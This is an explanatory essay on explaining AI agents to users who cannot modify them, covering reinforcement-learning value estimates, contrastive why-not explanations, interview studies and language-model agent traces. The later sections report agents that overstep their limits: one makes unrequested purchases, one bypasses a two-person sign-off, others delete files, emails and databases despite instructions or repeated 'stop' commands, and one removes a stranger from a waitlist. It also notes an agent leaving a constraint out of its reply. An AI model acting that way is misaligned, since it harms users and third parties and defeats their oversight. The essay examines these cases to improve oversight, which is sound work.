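# Explanations of AI agents for users who cannot modify the agent

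## Why users who cannot change an agent need their own kind of explanation

An AI agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions in some environment. Examples include a household robot, a program that plays a video game, and a language model that changes a flight booking through an airline's software. Research in explainable AI tries to produce understandable accounts of why agents, and simpler systems that only classify or predict, behave as they do. Developers use these accounts to find and fix faults. Most people who deal with an agent are outside users. They may own it, work beside it or live with its decisions, but they cannot retrain it, edit its code or change the rewards that shaped it. An explanation that serves a developer well can therefore give them nothing they can act on.

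Take a robot that can reach a room by two routes. The shorter one runs past a staircase. During training the robot lost points whenever it came close to the stairs, and it now goes the long way round. Its owner expected the short route and asks why. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use a case like this to compare two answers. One is that the short route has a lower expected value. This is true, and the owner can do nothing with it. The other is that the short route passes the stairs. An owner who knows that can expect the same detour tomorrow, or can block off the stairs. (Whether a gate would really change the route is a further matter: the robot has to register the gate, and its training has to have left it able to treat guarded stairs differently from open ones. But the owner at least has something to try.)

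### Developers, outside users and people in between

"Lower expected value" tells a developer little too, but she can act on it. She can look up the penalty for being near the stairs, decide it is too high, lower it and retrain the robot.

*Interactive Explanations* (2021) describes a cycle of this kind with a bot that plays *Super Mario Bros.* Participants paused the game near a bad move, searched for the exact frame where it began, asked the bot for an explanation, read the answer, changed the bot's behaviour through dropdown menus and tested the result. Most of them preferred to ask why the bot had not done something else, and 92.30% got it through the level. The paper's percentages fit a group as small as thirteen people, so the success rate deserves little weight. The procedure is more instructive, because a user who cannot modify the bot can follow it only as far as reading the answer.

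Some definitions also assume that the person receiving the explanation can change the system, as a developer can. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) calls an explanation actionable if it "suggests realizable changes to the AI system" that lead to a desired outcome. The surrounding discussion allows that a user might change the problem instead, which would cover the gate, but the definition does not. Taken literally, it implies that no explanation of the robot could be actionable for its owner.

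Riedl (2019), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, observes that most work on looking inside neural networks serves "power-users" who want to debug a model. He thinks a non-expert is more likely to want remedy, meaning a way to correct a perceived failure or seek compensation for it. The user then needs enough information to decide what to do, since a dirty sensor calls for a different response from a gap in what the agent learned. Sometimes the information is the whole remedy, because the agent worked as intended and the user only had to revise an expectation. The stairs example fits this view well, but it is Riedl's judgement, and he reports no data on what non-experts ask for.

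Many people fall somewhere between the owner and the developer. For example, an operator who can mark rooms as off limits changes what the robot does without changing what it learned. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) classifies people by their role around a system. Creators build the system, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, executors make decisions based on those outputs, decision-subjects are affected by those decisions, examiners audit the system, and data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train it. One person can hold several roles. Someone planning a drive on a phone is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. At a lender, the clerk who uses the system is the operator, the senior staff who act on its output are the executors, and the loan applicant is the decision-subject.

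Some cases are hard to classify even under this scheme. For a system that recommends medical treatment, Tomsett and colleagues could not agree whether the executor was the doctor, who answers for the treatment, or the patient, who ultimately chooses it. Both are outside users, but the doctor can overrule a recommendation immediately, while the patient may need to learn that a system was involved before she can object. Interests can also conflict, as when a loan applicant wants to know how to get a better risk score and the lender fears that applicants who know will game it.

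### How a reinforcement-learning agent loses its reasons

The robot learned its route by reinforcement learning. At each moment, the robot, or *agent*, is in a *state*, which here means its position and sensor readings. It takes an *action*, such as moving one step. The environment then enters a new state and returns a numerical *reward*, positive for reaching the room and negative for being near the stairs. After many attempts, the agent has a *policy*, a rule for picking an action in each state.

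Rewards often arrive long after the action that earned them, so the agent needs an estimate of where an action leads. The usual one is the action value, written $Q(s,a)$, which is the total future reward that the agent expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\,\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the action itself, $r_1$ the reward one step later, and so on. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible outcomes if the agent keeps to its policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At 0.95, a reward of 1 four steps away adds only 0.81. The simplest policy takes the action with the highest $Q$. Other agents use value estimates only during training, to improve a separate policy.

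The agent needs only one number per action in order to act, but that number doesn't show what produced it. The penalty near the stairs went into the sum and lowered the value of the short route, just as a longer path or a smaller prize at the end could have. Alabdulkarim and colleagues later gave some participants explanations built only from such values, for instance that the average $Q$ was 9.84 if the agent went up and 9.66 if it went down. A reader can see that the value for going up is 0.18 higher, but not what the 0.18 represents.

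*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that readers can check by hand. A drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a treasure chest worth 4 points. The discount factor is 0.95.

| Route | At once | 1 step on | 2 steps on | 3 steps on | 4 steps on | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
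| Down (coins) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up (chest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Without discounting, the two routes are worth the same, so the drone goes down because the coins come sooner. Someone who wanted it to fetch the chest could use this by removing any one coin. The lower route would then be worth at most 2.71, and going up would be the better choice, provided that the drone's estimates hold for the altered layout. No one could work this out from the values 3.52 and 3.26 alone.

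*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that, in general, no method can reconstruct the missing detail afterwards. In its counterexample, an agent has two possible first moves, which lead to different states. From either state, the better finish earns 2 and the worse one earns 1. Both first moves therefore have a value of 2, and somebody who sees only that value cannot tell which move the agent will make. The theorem covers problems with more than one best policy. A similar problem arises in the drone example without a tie, since the rewards in each row add up to $Q$ but $Q$ cannot be split back into the row.

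Users could run the policy in a simulator to see the route the agent takes, but this may not show what the agent learned to expect from that route, which can differ from what happens. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games. It overestimated the risk of going over 21 on the next card, so it stopped drawing too early. A simulation of the real game gives the true risk, which doesn't explain why the agent stopped early. They conclude that a system has to record such expectations while it trains. Experiential Explanations, a method from Alabdulkarim and colleagues, likewise trains extra models alongside the policy to track where rewards came from.

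Non-experts seem to notice that they learn little from an agent's values. In a user trial by Cruz, Young and colleagues (*Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, 2022), they rated explanations based on an action's chance of success above technical explanations based on $Q$-values. These ratings measure which explanations people liked, which is weaker evidence than what people could do afterwards.

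### Language-model agents and their traces

A language-model agent, by contrast, is built around a model that produces text, which developers connect to tools such as a search engine, a database or a booking system. Given a request, the agent writes out a step, calls a tool, takes in the result and continues until it sends a final reply. The software around it records the messages, tool calls and results in order, and this record is called the *execution trace*.

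*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes such a run as a chain of states, actions and observations, and argues that the whole chain needs explaining. A user may want to know why the agent chose one tool over another, or why it never recovered from an early mistake. Older methods, which score how much each part of an input influenced one output, were not designed to answer such questions. Users may also need explanations more as agents do more unprompted. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) argues that people who hand a whole task to an agent need less routine interaction with it but more communication to oversee it.

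Traces are often too long and complex for non-technical users to inspect, as Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*. The existing tools for analysing them mostly help developers to debug. So a trace may not solve the problem that $Q$ creates, even though it is largely in words and keeps the steps. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) note in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* that the earliest agent explanations were also raw reasoning traces, which made sense only to readers with the system designer's knowledge.

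A trace also combines a log of tool calls and their results with text that the agent generated about its own reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this stated reasoning may not be what caused the output, though it also cites evidence that written-out reasoning can play a causal part in sufficiently large models. Chaduvula and colleagues therefore recommend checking each stated intention against the tool call and result that followed.

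The reply that the user sees is also separate from the agent's private reasoning. In a retail case from *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), an agent helping a customer return and cancel items noted a relevant constraint in its private reasoning but left it out of its reply. The customer therefore never saw the constraint, although the developer had it in the log.

### True explanations and usable ones

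"The robot took the long way this morning because the short way passes the stairs" is a *local* explanation because it concerns a single decision. "The robot keeps away from stairs" is a *global* explanation because it covers behaviour across many situations. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives rules extracted from the policy and selected scenes of the agent at work as examples of global explanations for reinforcement-learning agents. An owner deciding whether to buy a stair gate probably wants the global explanation, while an owner who is late and wondering where the robot is wants the local one.

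The owner's original question was a *why-not question*, a request to explain why the agent did not take the action the user expected. Her expectation must have come from a *mental model* of the robot, a working picture of what it does and why. The detour showed that this model was wrong somewhere. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tried to measure such models directly, with 124 participants and an agent that played a simple strategy game.

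*Actionability* is how far an explanation enables its user to do something. In *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, Mansi and Riedl (2023) count a changed belief as an action because beliefs shape what people do next, including whether they keep using a system. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers. One doctor said that certain information would make them trust the application more, but conceded that this was "not an active verb". The broad definition suits outside users, who often have little to change besides their beliefs. But under this definition, an explanation that persuades people of a falsehood is also actionable.

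So an explanation should be faithful as well as actionable. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what drove the agent's behaviour. Rosenfeld and Richardson distinguish it from justification, which is an argument that a decision was right and need not reflect how the system reached that decision.

An explanation can be faithful to how an agent works and still be useless to the user, and "lower expected value" is the clearest example. Mansi and colleagues also point to earlier studies in which explanations did well on technical tests but gave non-technical users little to act on. A doctor might want to know whether a system that recommends doses accounted for harmful drug interactions, and an accurate list of the variables that most influenced the dose could easily fail to tell them.

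The opposite failure, a plausible explanation that is wrong, is harder to spot. Riedl describes a technique called rationale generation, in which researchers collect the explanations people give while doing a task similar to the agent's, then train a neural network to turn the agent's internal state into similar explanations. The results sound like something a person would say, and he reports that they promote trust and comfort among non-experts, but nothing guarantees that they are correct. Suppose such a system generated the explanation that a robot took the long route because the floor on the short one was wet. If the owner dried the floor and the robot took the long route again on the next trip, she would at least learn that the explanation was wrong. A loan applicant given an equally plausible but wrong reason for a refusal might spend a year fixing something that had not affected the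 decision.

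## What these users can do and what they need to know

The robot's owner can do more than put up a stair gate. If she knows that the robot will take the long way, she can send it off earlier. She can specify the route, if the robot accepts instructions that detailed, or stop it when it turns the wrong way. On a busy day she can do the errand herself. She can also buy another robot or complain to the manufacturer.

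A person who asks a language-model agent to change a flight has similar options, but some matter more and others less. She cannot rearrange the airline's software as she might rearrange a hallway, but she can easily reword her request. A chance to refuse the payment may help her more than anything she could do afterwards.

These options call for different information. Knowing that the robot avoids stairs helps the owner plan her morning, but to complain she also needs to know who handles complaints. The table below pairs each action with the information it seems to require. Three of the seven rows rest mainly on interviews in which Mansi and colleagues asked doctors and teachers what they would want to know about an AI system and what they would do with that information. The other four are inferences. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes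 problems that support some of them, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses incidents that support others. None of these researchers gave people the information and then observed whether they acted on it.

| Action | What the user needs to know | Basis for the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent and plan around it | What it tends to do in which conditions, and what else could happen | Study: interviews |
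| Alter the surroundings | Which feature the agent responds to, and whether it would register the change | Inference from the robot and drone examples |
| Reword the request | How the agent interpreted the request, and what it had to guess | Inference from failed requests in Bansal and colleagues |
| Approve or stop | What the agent will do next, whether anyone can undo it, how long there is to object and which control works | Inference from incidents in Wang and colleagues |
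| Choose when to rely on it | What data lie behind the output, and whether sources the user already trusts agree | Study: interviews |
| Switch to another agent | How the alternative handles the same task, and what the change would cost | Inference; the interview study mentions switching only as one way to stop using a system |
| Report or contest | What happened, who can correct it and how soon | Study: interviews, for reporting errors and asking for help; inference for reversing an agent's action |

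### Actions in the research literature

Mansi and Riedl looked in earlier research for pairings between the information in explanations and the actions it supports. They selected 30 survey papers on explainable AI for close reading and kept 11, leaving out those that catalogued techniques rather than the information in explanations. They sorted that information into ten categories and listed, for each one, the actions that the surveys mentioned as a purpose or possible result of an explanation.

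Apart from changes of mind, the list contains seven kinds of interaction with the system, such as clicking to request more information, and six external actions, such as asking another person for help or giving up on the system. It includes contesting a decision, reporting a bias and requesting an audit.

Nearly all the surveys mentioned explanations of the individual case and of how the model works. No more than two mentioned knowledge from outside the system, responsibility for the model, the wider effects of following its recommendations, or the assumptions built into it about its users. Outside knowledge can be as simple as the average interest rate that banks charge on home loans. An applicant who sees that average beside her own rate has grounds to contest the offer or try another bank. No analysis of the lender's model would have given her that figure.

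Users may be able to take more actions than the short list in the literature suggests. The surveys were about explanations, so an action could be missing because no author thought to mention it.

### What doctors and teachers said they would do

Interviews can reveal actions that researchers would not think of. Mansi and colleagues asked each of their nine doctors to imagine being the attending physician at a large hospital, where an AI system recommends drug doses for a patient whom other doctors are also treating. The five teachers imagined using a system that recommends which computer science course a student should take. Each participant saw a realistic mockup of the system's screen, with buttons that did nothing, and talked through what they would do and what they would expect each part to show. The interviews lasted 72 minutes on average.

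The researchers took 737 quotations from the recordings and labelled every action and every kind of information in them. They identified 60 different actions: 30 changes in the user's mental state, 13 interactions with the system and 17 external actions. The last two groups make 30 actions outside the user's head, compared with 13 in the surveys. Part of the increase comes from how the researchers categorised actions. For example, they counted a doctor messaging a colleague through the system and phoning a colleague as two different actions.

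The researchers applied labels for mental actions 2,190 times, compared with 200 for interactions with the system and 270 for external actions, so mental actions make up 82% of all labels. But a quotation received between three and four action labels on average, and several mental labels have similar meanings. For example, "understand the data that influence the output" and "understand variables and/or data used to make the system" are separate actions, and a doctor's comment about blood glucose could easily receive both. The figures show that participants talked much more about understanding and judging than about doing, but not how often people would do either at work.

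The information that participants wanted fell into 12 categories. Five concern the model and how its creators built it:

- how the current patient's or student's data connect to the output;
- what the output would be if the data were different;
- technical specifications, including accuracy;
- the creators' assumptions about users;
- the sources of the data.

Explanation methods that start from the model mostly deal with the first three. Even there, participants wanted to know what followed from the information. One teacher, told that a system was 95% accurate, supposed this was good but asked what happens to the other 5% and whether those people would know how to correct the mistake. Technical specifications led to only two kinds of direct interaction with the system: asking for more information and modifying how the algorithm operates. Outside users generally cannot modify the algorithm.

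The remaining seven categories concern the system's consequences and the people and institutions around it. A method that uses only the model cannot provide this information.

Participants mentioned *trusted outside references* more often than any other category. Doctors wanted practice guidelines and PubMed, a database of medical research, available alongside the recommendation so that they could compare the two. A teacher liked a chart that compared a student's skills with the state average. In each case the participant could check the output without understanding the model. However, the mock screen included a search bar for such material, and many participants relied on it heavily, so the screen's design may be part of the reason they mentioned references most often.

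*Other users' experience* covers whether colleagues accepted or rejected a recommendation, and why. It could reveal an obstacle to treatment that another doctor had already run into. Its value depended on who the colleague was. One doctor said that a pain specialist's rejection of a drug would count differently from a third-year trainee's. Another worried that other users' reports about the consequences of using a system would spread anecdotes at the expense of evidence. Participants therefore wanted to know the qualifications of the other users and of the people who built the system. They also wanted to know how their own decisions fitted in with those of colleagues, and one doctor needed to avoid counteracting what the patient's other doctors were doing.

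*Routes to support* are ways to report a problem or get help, together with what happens next. This category had more external actions than any other. Speed mattered a great deal. One doctor wanted an answer to a medical question within 20 minutes, and a teacher said that waiting a semester for a correction would destroy their faith in the system. A contact form that doesn't say when someone will reply would have been of little use to either.

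The last two categories are consequences for the user and consequences for other people, such as patients and parents. One doctor wanted to see the price of each drug beside the recommendation to judge whether a patient could afford to keep taking it. The price may not have affected the model's output, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of that output could omit the price.

### Whether a change of belief counts as an action

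Nearly everything these participants said they would do with an explanation counts as action if the definition includes mental actions, but fewer than a fifth of the labels remain if it doesn't. Mansi and colleagues support including them with examples of thoughts that lead to later choices. One doctor would have started to think of other treatments after seeing which variables the system had used, in case the patient had reacted badly to the recommended drug before. Two others described getting frustrated by incorrect justifications and deciding not to use the system. It would be odd to credit the explanation with the final decision in these cases and ignore the thought that led to it.

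But the category is broad enough to include having feelings about the system and noticing that an AI produced something. It even covers "lower expected value", the explanation that left the robot's owner with nothing to try, because it gave her a new belief about the robot. If a new belief is enough, almost any explanation that someone understands is actionable, and the word no longer separates good explanations from useless ones.

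A narrower rule would count a change of belief only if one of the user's choices depends on it. An owner who learns that the robot avoids stairs can send it earlier, so her new belief counts. The doctor who expected to trust the application more is a harder case. The extra trust matters to the patient if it decides whether the doctor follows the recommendation, but it only reassures a doctor who would have prescribed the same dose anyway.

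The interview totals do not show which of these is more common, because the scheme classes choosing a different course of action as mental, along with feelings and understanding. To separate them, a study would have to set a task in which the belief changes what people do. Mansi and colleagues propose a similar approach for developers, who would state in advance which action a piece of information should support and then check whether users take it. In their example, a developer expects child welfare workers to change a decision after seeing a risk score, but finds that the workers mostly want to discuss the case with a colleague.

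### From recommendations to agents

The interviews were limited to 14 participants from two professions, whom the researchers found through online messages, their own contacts and referrals. The participants described what they would do in an imagined situation with a screen that did not respond. Mansi and colleagues call the findings formative and expect other fields to differ.

The type of system matters even more. In both scenarios, the system only made a recommendation, and a doctor or teacher took any action that followed. None of the 60 actions is interrupting the system partway through a task, because the system never carried one out. An agent carries out tasks itself, so the user may have to follow a sequence of actions as it unfolds rather than read a recommendation.

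*How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017) studied people who explain such sequences for a living. It analysed commentary on ten professional matches of *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which two players build armies and fight in real time. The 16 commentators could not hear their audience, so they had to guess what viewers wanted to know. The study sorted 1,024 explanations from the commentary by the unspoken question each one answered.

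| Unspoken question | Number of explanations |
|---|---|
| What is the player doing, or what is the state of the game? | 595 |
| What could happen? | 376 |
| How should one play? | 233 |
| Was that a good or bad move? | 112 |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 |
| Why did the player not do something else? | 6 |

Some explanations answered more than one question, so the numbers add up to more than 1,024.

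The near absence of "why" surprised the researchers, because about 48 of 250 people in an earlier study had asked for that kind of explanation. They suggest two reasons. Viewers of professional matches may know the game so well that little surprises them, so they have less need to ask why. Or viewers may want reasons that commentators have no time to give during a match, since a reason usually links a past event to a present one. It was often enough for commentators to describe what was happening and guess what would come next. General rules also helped viewers work out reasons for themselves. For example, when one pair said that a threat across the map called for more fighters and fewer workers, viewers could infer why the player had stopped making workers.

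The first reason would not apply to the robot's owner, who asked her question because the robot surprised her. The second might apply if she has only seconds to decide whether to stop it. A sentence about what the robot is doing and where it will go next could then be more useful than an explanation of how it was trained, which she can ask for later.

The commentators kept a display of the players' unfinished construction projects on screen almost constantly. They switched to a single player's view 36 times, 29 of them to see what that player's scouts had or had not found. They opened separate displays of how well the players were doing only 18 times across the ten matches, although some basic figures were always visible. Dodge and colleagues conclude that explanations of agents should focus more on what an agent is doing and what it can see, and less on performance scores. The owner with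 the stair gate, for example, lacks information about what the robot can see.

This evidence is about skilled human players and what experts chose to say, so it is only a guide to what users of an AI agent need. It also shows that even experts can miss important events while watching. One pair of commentators was following a fight at one base and noticed only afterwards that the other player had lost a base elsewhere. A person supervising an agent may miss more, because commentating is a full-time job and a supervisor usually has something else to do.

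### Before the agent acts

Bansal and colleagues list five things that a user may need to learn from a tool-using agent: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, whether it caused side effects and whether it achieved the goal. The user also has to give the agent the goal, their preferences and feedback for next time. The researchers drew the list from their experience of building agents and from earlier literature, and many of their examples are hypothetical, so the list suggests what to look for but does not establish what users need most.

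Two of the examples are real, and both show how hard it is to know when to rely on an agent or how to instruct it. In the first, ChatGPT drew a chart that was supposed to show a public dataset about leaves, but it used simulated data. ChatGPT could sometimes browse the web, but the part that ran code had no internet access. A user who had read only that it could browse the web would have expected real data, so a plain list of capabilities could have made matters worse. The user needed to know that this chart did not use the dataset.

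In the second case, the researchers asked two systems for recent papers that cited a certain earlier paper. Microsoft's Copilot returned links to the earlier paper. ChatGPT returned two citing papers, although a few hundred existed. A user who can see how each system interpreted the request can tell Copilot that she wants papers that cite the earlier one, and can give ChatGPT a minimum number of papers to return. An apology and an offer to try again would not give her the information she needs to make either correction. The table counts this row as an inference because it is unknown whether the new wording would have worked.

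A misunderstood search usually does little harm, because the user can read the result and ask again. When an agent can spend money or delete files, the user may need to catch the misunderstanding before the agent acts. Wang and colleagues collected cases in which people could not do this. They searched two public databases of AI incidents, checked 950 candidates against the original reports, and kept 695 in which something went wrong between a deployed system and the people using or encountering it. They sorted these breakdowns into 12 types.

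The most common type of incident, with 261 cases, was a system doing more than the user thought they had delegated. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card. He needed to know beforehand that asking the agent to search could lead to a purchase, so a later explanation of why it chose that shop would not have met his need.

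Bansal and colleagues recommend that an agent ask the user before taking steps that are expensive, irreversible or likely to conflict with the user's preferences, but not before every step. In one of their hypothetical examples, an agent reports each minor change to a person's social media posts, and the user overlooks the one notice among dozens saying that a post will now appear during a sensitive event. Requiring approval also fails if the agent can get around the requirement. Wang and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent that inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the rule that two people must sign off on changes to live systems.

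### While it acts, and afterwards

A better explanation helps only in incidents where the user lacked information, not in those where she had it and could do nothing. Wang and colleagues report that one person asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. A list of the files, shown before the deletion, might have saved the photographs.

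A director of alignment at Meta had the opposite problem. She watched an OpenClaw agent begin to delete emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. She knew what the agent was doing and that it was wrong. She needed a command that worked from her phone, or at least to know that typing "stop" would not work. In a third case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, which left no time to read an explanation.

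For this reason, the "approve or stop" row of the table includes the available time and the control that works, as well as the agent's next step. Wang and colleagues also point out that a rule typed into a request is only one more instruction for the agent to weigh. For example, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's database although he had told it to change nothing. Users who mistake a typed rule for a hard limit will supervise the agent less closely than they should.

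Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can know, stop and undo depends heavily on how an organisation sets up an agent, for instance on how much the agent does before a person checks it again. The cases make this plausible, since 54 of the 60 incidents in which people had no useful chance to intervene involved systems that largely acted by themselves. But the counts come from reports by journalists and others, which favour severe cases and consumer products, and the more autonomous systems also tend to be more recent. Wang and colleagues did not run the same model on the same task under different settings. Trials in which users correct a running agent can test the role of setup more directly.

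After a failure, the user needs to know what changed and whether anyone can reverse it. Bansal and colleagues suggest a summary of significant side effects, especially irreversible ones. In their hypothetical example, an agent books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better price. A user who learned of the card from the summary could cancel it. But a summary cannot restore deleted data. Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files. The command it used skips the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed.

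Reporting or contesting an agent's action is hardest for people who never used the agent. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was exploring a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waiting list to find out whether it could. When its user asked it to undo the removal, it replied that it could not restore the place. The user at least had an account of what had happened, but the other member had no connection with the agent or its user. A legal right to an explanation, where one exists, would help her only if she knew that an agent was involved and whom to ask.

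## Answering "why did it not do what I expected?"

The robot's owner asked about the detour because she had expected the short route, so the answer has to address her expectation as well as the robot's behaviour. Several methods for reinforcement-learning agents take the user's expectation as an input, work out what would have happened if the agent had acted that way, and report how this differs from the outcome of the agent's own choice.

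### Why surprise leads to a comparison

People tend to ask for explanations of events that seem abnormal or unexpected, according to research reviewed in Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Software users seem to do the same. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites work by Lim and Dey in which users asked for comparisons with an alternative more often when an application's behaviour seemed inappropriate.

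Miller calls what happened the *fact* and what did not happen the *foil*, terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. People often don't state the foil, although the right answer depends on it. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives the example of Mr Jones, who opens a window because he is hot. This explains why he didn't leave the window shut, but not why he didn't turn on the air conditioner, since being hot is a reason for that too. Likewise, "the short way passes the stairs" is an answer for an owner who expected the short route, but not for one who expected the robot to stay on its charger.

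Some researchers Miller cites doubt that every question has a foil. In their view, a merely curious person wants the whole chain of causes, and comparisons come up when something unexpected happens. The dispute matters little here, because a surprised user has a foil in mind on either view.

A comparison can also be shorter than a full explanation because it can leave out every cause the two cases share. Miller's later paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), argues that many AI systems lose this advantage. When asked about a fact and a foil, they return a complete explanation of each, and the user has to find the difference.

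It is less certain whether such comparisons help people in practice. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested them with agents that work from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The comparisons were much shorter than full explanations, and there was some evidence that participants preferred them and trusted the system more. But it was not clear that explanations of any kind helped, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than no explanation.

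### Comparing consequences and tracing causes

To answer a why-not question, a system has to know where the alternative would have led, and the agent did not take it. One solution comes from van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. In their example, an agent crosses a grid by moving up and then right. A user asks why it did not go right until it hit a wall and then up. The system turns this suggestion into a second policy by adding a bonus to the agent's action values:

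$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

$Q_t$ is what the agent learned, $Q_I$ is the bonus for the actions that the user suggested, and $Q_f$ gives the foil policy. Near the agent's current position, the bonus is large enough to outweigh $Q_t$. It fades with distance, so the foil policy gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour. If the system forced the agent to follow the suggestion exactly, the simulation would no longer show how this agent would have continued.

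A model of the environment then simulates both policies, and classifiers translate the results into terms a user can understand, such as being next to a forest or in a trap. Finally, the system lists the consequences of the agent's policy that the foil policy would not have had. For the robot, this list might contain only a long corridor, because the stairs are on the route the robot avoided. Van der Waa and colleagues also describe a two-sided version that adds the consequences unique to the foil, which the owner would need to learn about the stairs.

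Users can also have alternatives in mind that are less specific than a list of moves. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses language models to interpret users' questions and distinguishes between a different action at one moment, a different manner of acting, and a different overall strategy.

The evidence for van der Waa and colleagues' method is limited to people's preferences. In a pilot survey, 82 participants saw pairs of example explanations for the grid and chose the one that better helped them understand the agent. The survey did not test what they had understood. Participants favoured explanations that covered the whole policy and gave plenty of information. The researchers point out that explanations of a single move may have seemed trivial, since the best next move was usually obvious.

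*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) did include such a test. Its method starts from a hand-drawn graph of how an agent's actions affect its environment. For an agent that plays a simplified version of *StarCraft II*, the graph links actions such as constructing a building to the numbers of buildings and units, and links those numbers to the enemy losses that earn reward. Regression models learn the size of each effect while the agent trains.

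If a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks, the system follows both actions through the graph to the rewards at the end. It then compares the current situation with the one in which, according to the graph and the learned equations, building a barracks would be the best choice. The only relevant difference is that the agent has one supply depot now and would have three in the other situation. The system therefore answers that the agent built the supply depot to have more of them, because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

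In the study, 120 participants in four equal groups watched five short clips of the agent playing. Three of the groups could ask why and why-not questions. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
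|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
| Causal graph with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that an action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants made significantly better predictions with the basic causal explanations than with no explanation (p = 0.006) or with explanations that only named variables (p = 0.034), but the detailed version brought no significant improvement. If "I don't know" counts as wrong, the basic version raised the average from about 4.2 to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight. Participants also rated these explanations as more complete and satisfying than the ones that only named variables, but the effect on trust was not significant.

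Someone has to draw the graph, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies as the method's shortcoming. The explanations may also be unfaithful to the agent, because the graph describes what supply depots do in the game and the method does not consult the agent's own action values. The method could therefore give the same sensible explanation for an agent that had learned to build depots for a bad reason.

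### One predictor for each source of reward

Experiential Explanations, the method from Alabdulkarim and colleagues, requires less knowledge from developers. They have to identify each source of reward, such as the goal or the stairs, and briefly describe what happens there, without mapping how everything in the environment affects everything else.

While the agent trains, a separate model called an *influence predictor* trains alongside it for each source of reward. For a source $c$, the predictor learns

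$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

$r_c$ is the reward the agent receives from source $c$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state it reaches. The maximum is over all actions $a'$ available in $s'$. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so a penalty of −1 and a prize of 1 both count as 1. The predictor for the stairs treats rewards from every other source as zero. It learns from the agent's experience without affecting what the agent does, whereas reward decomposition splits up the agent's own value estimate.

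When a user asks why the agent did not take some other action, the system simulates the route the agent would follow by itself and the route it would follow if it were forced to take the user's suggested action and then continued as usual. For each route, the system records the highest influence that any action has in each state and averages these numbers.

For example, suppose stepping on an obstacle gives a reward of −1 and ends the run, and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the value that Alabdulkarim and colleagues used for their predictors in a simple grid world. In a square next to the obstacle, the agent can reach it in one step, so the highest influence is 1. Each additional step needed to reach the obstacle halves this value. The table shows two routes of three squares each.

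| Route | First square | Second square | Third square | Mean influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 (2 steps from the obstacle) | 1 (1 step) | 0.5 (2 steps) | 0.67 |
| Long | 0.125 (4 steps) | 0.25 (3 steps) | 0.125 (4 steps) | 0.17 |

The obstacle's influence is higher on the short route, so the system inserts the obstacle's name into a template about danger. The user reads that the short route passes through regions influenced by the dangerous obstacle and that the long one "feels safer". The explanation leaves out any source whose mean influence is similar on both routes, because it would not distinguish them.

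The template uses "feels" to express a comparison between 0.67 and 0.17. This wording did not satisfy one participant in the grid-world study, who asked "what makes the purple circles feel safer than the blue squares?" The explanation identified the dangerous object but not what made it dangerous.

### What an influence of 0.67 means

The value of 0.67 for the short route measures how reachable the obstacle is, not how much of the penalty the agent expects to receive. The formula takes the maximum over the next actions, so the calculation treats the agent as heading straight for the obstacle from wherever it is.

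A walker on a cliff path is two steps from the edge even if she has no intention of taking them. To estimate what the agent itself expects, the formula would have to replace the maximum with the action that the agent's policy would choose next:

$$U_c^{\pi}(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma\, U_c^{\pi}(s',\pi(s'))$$

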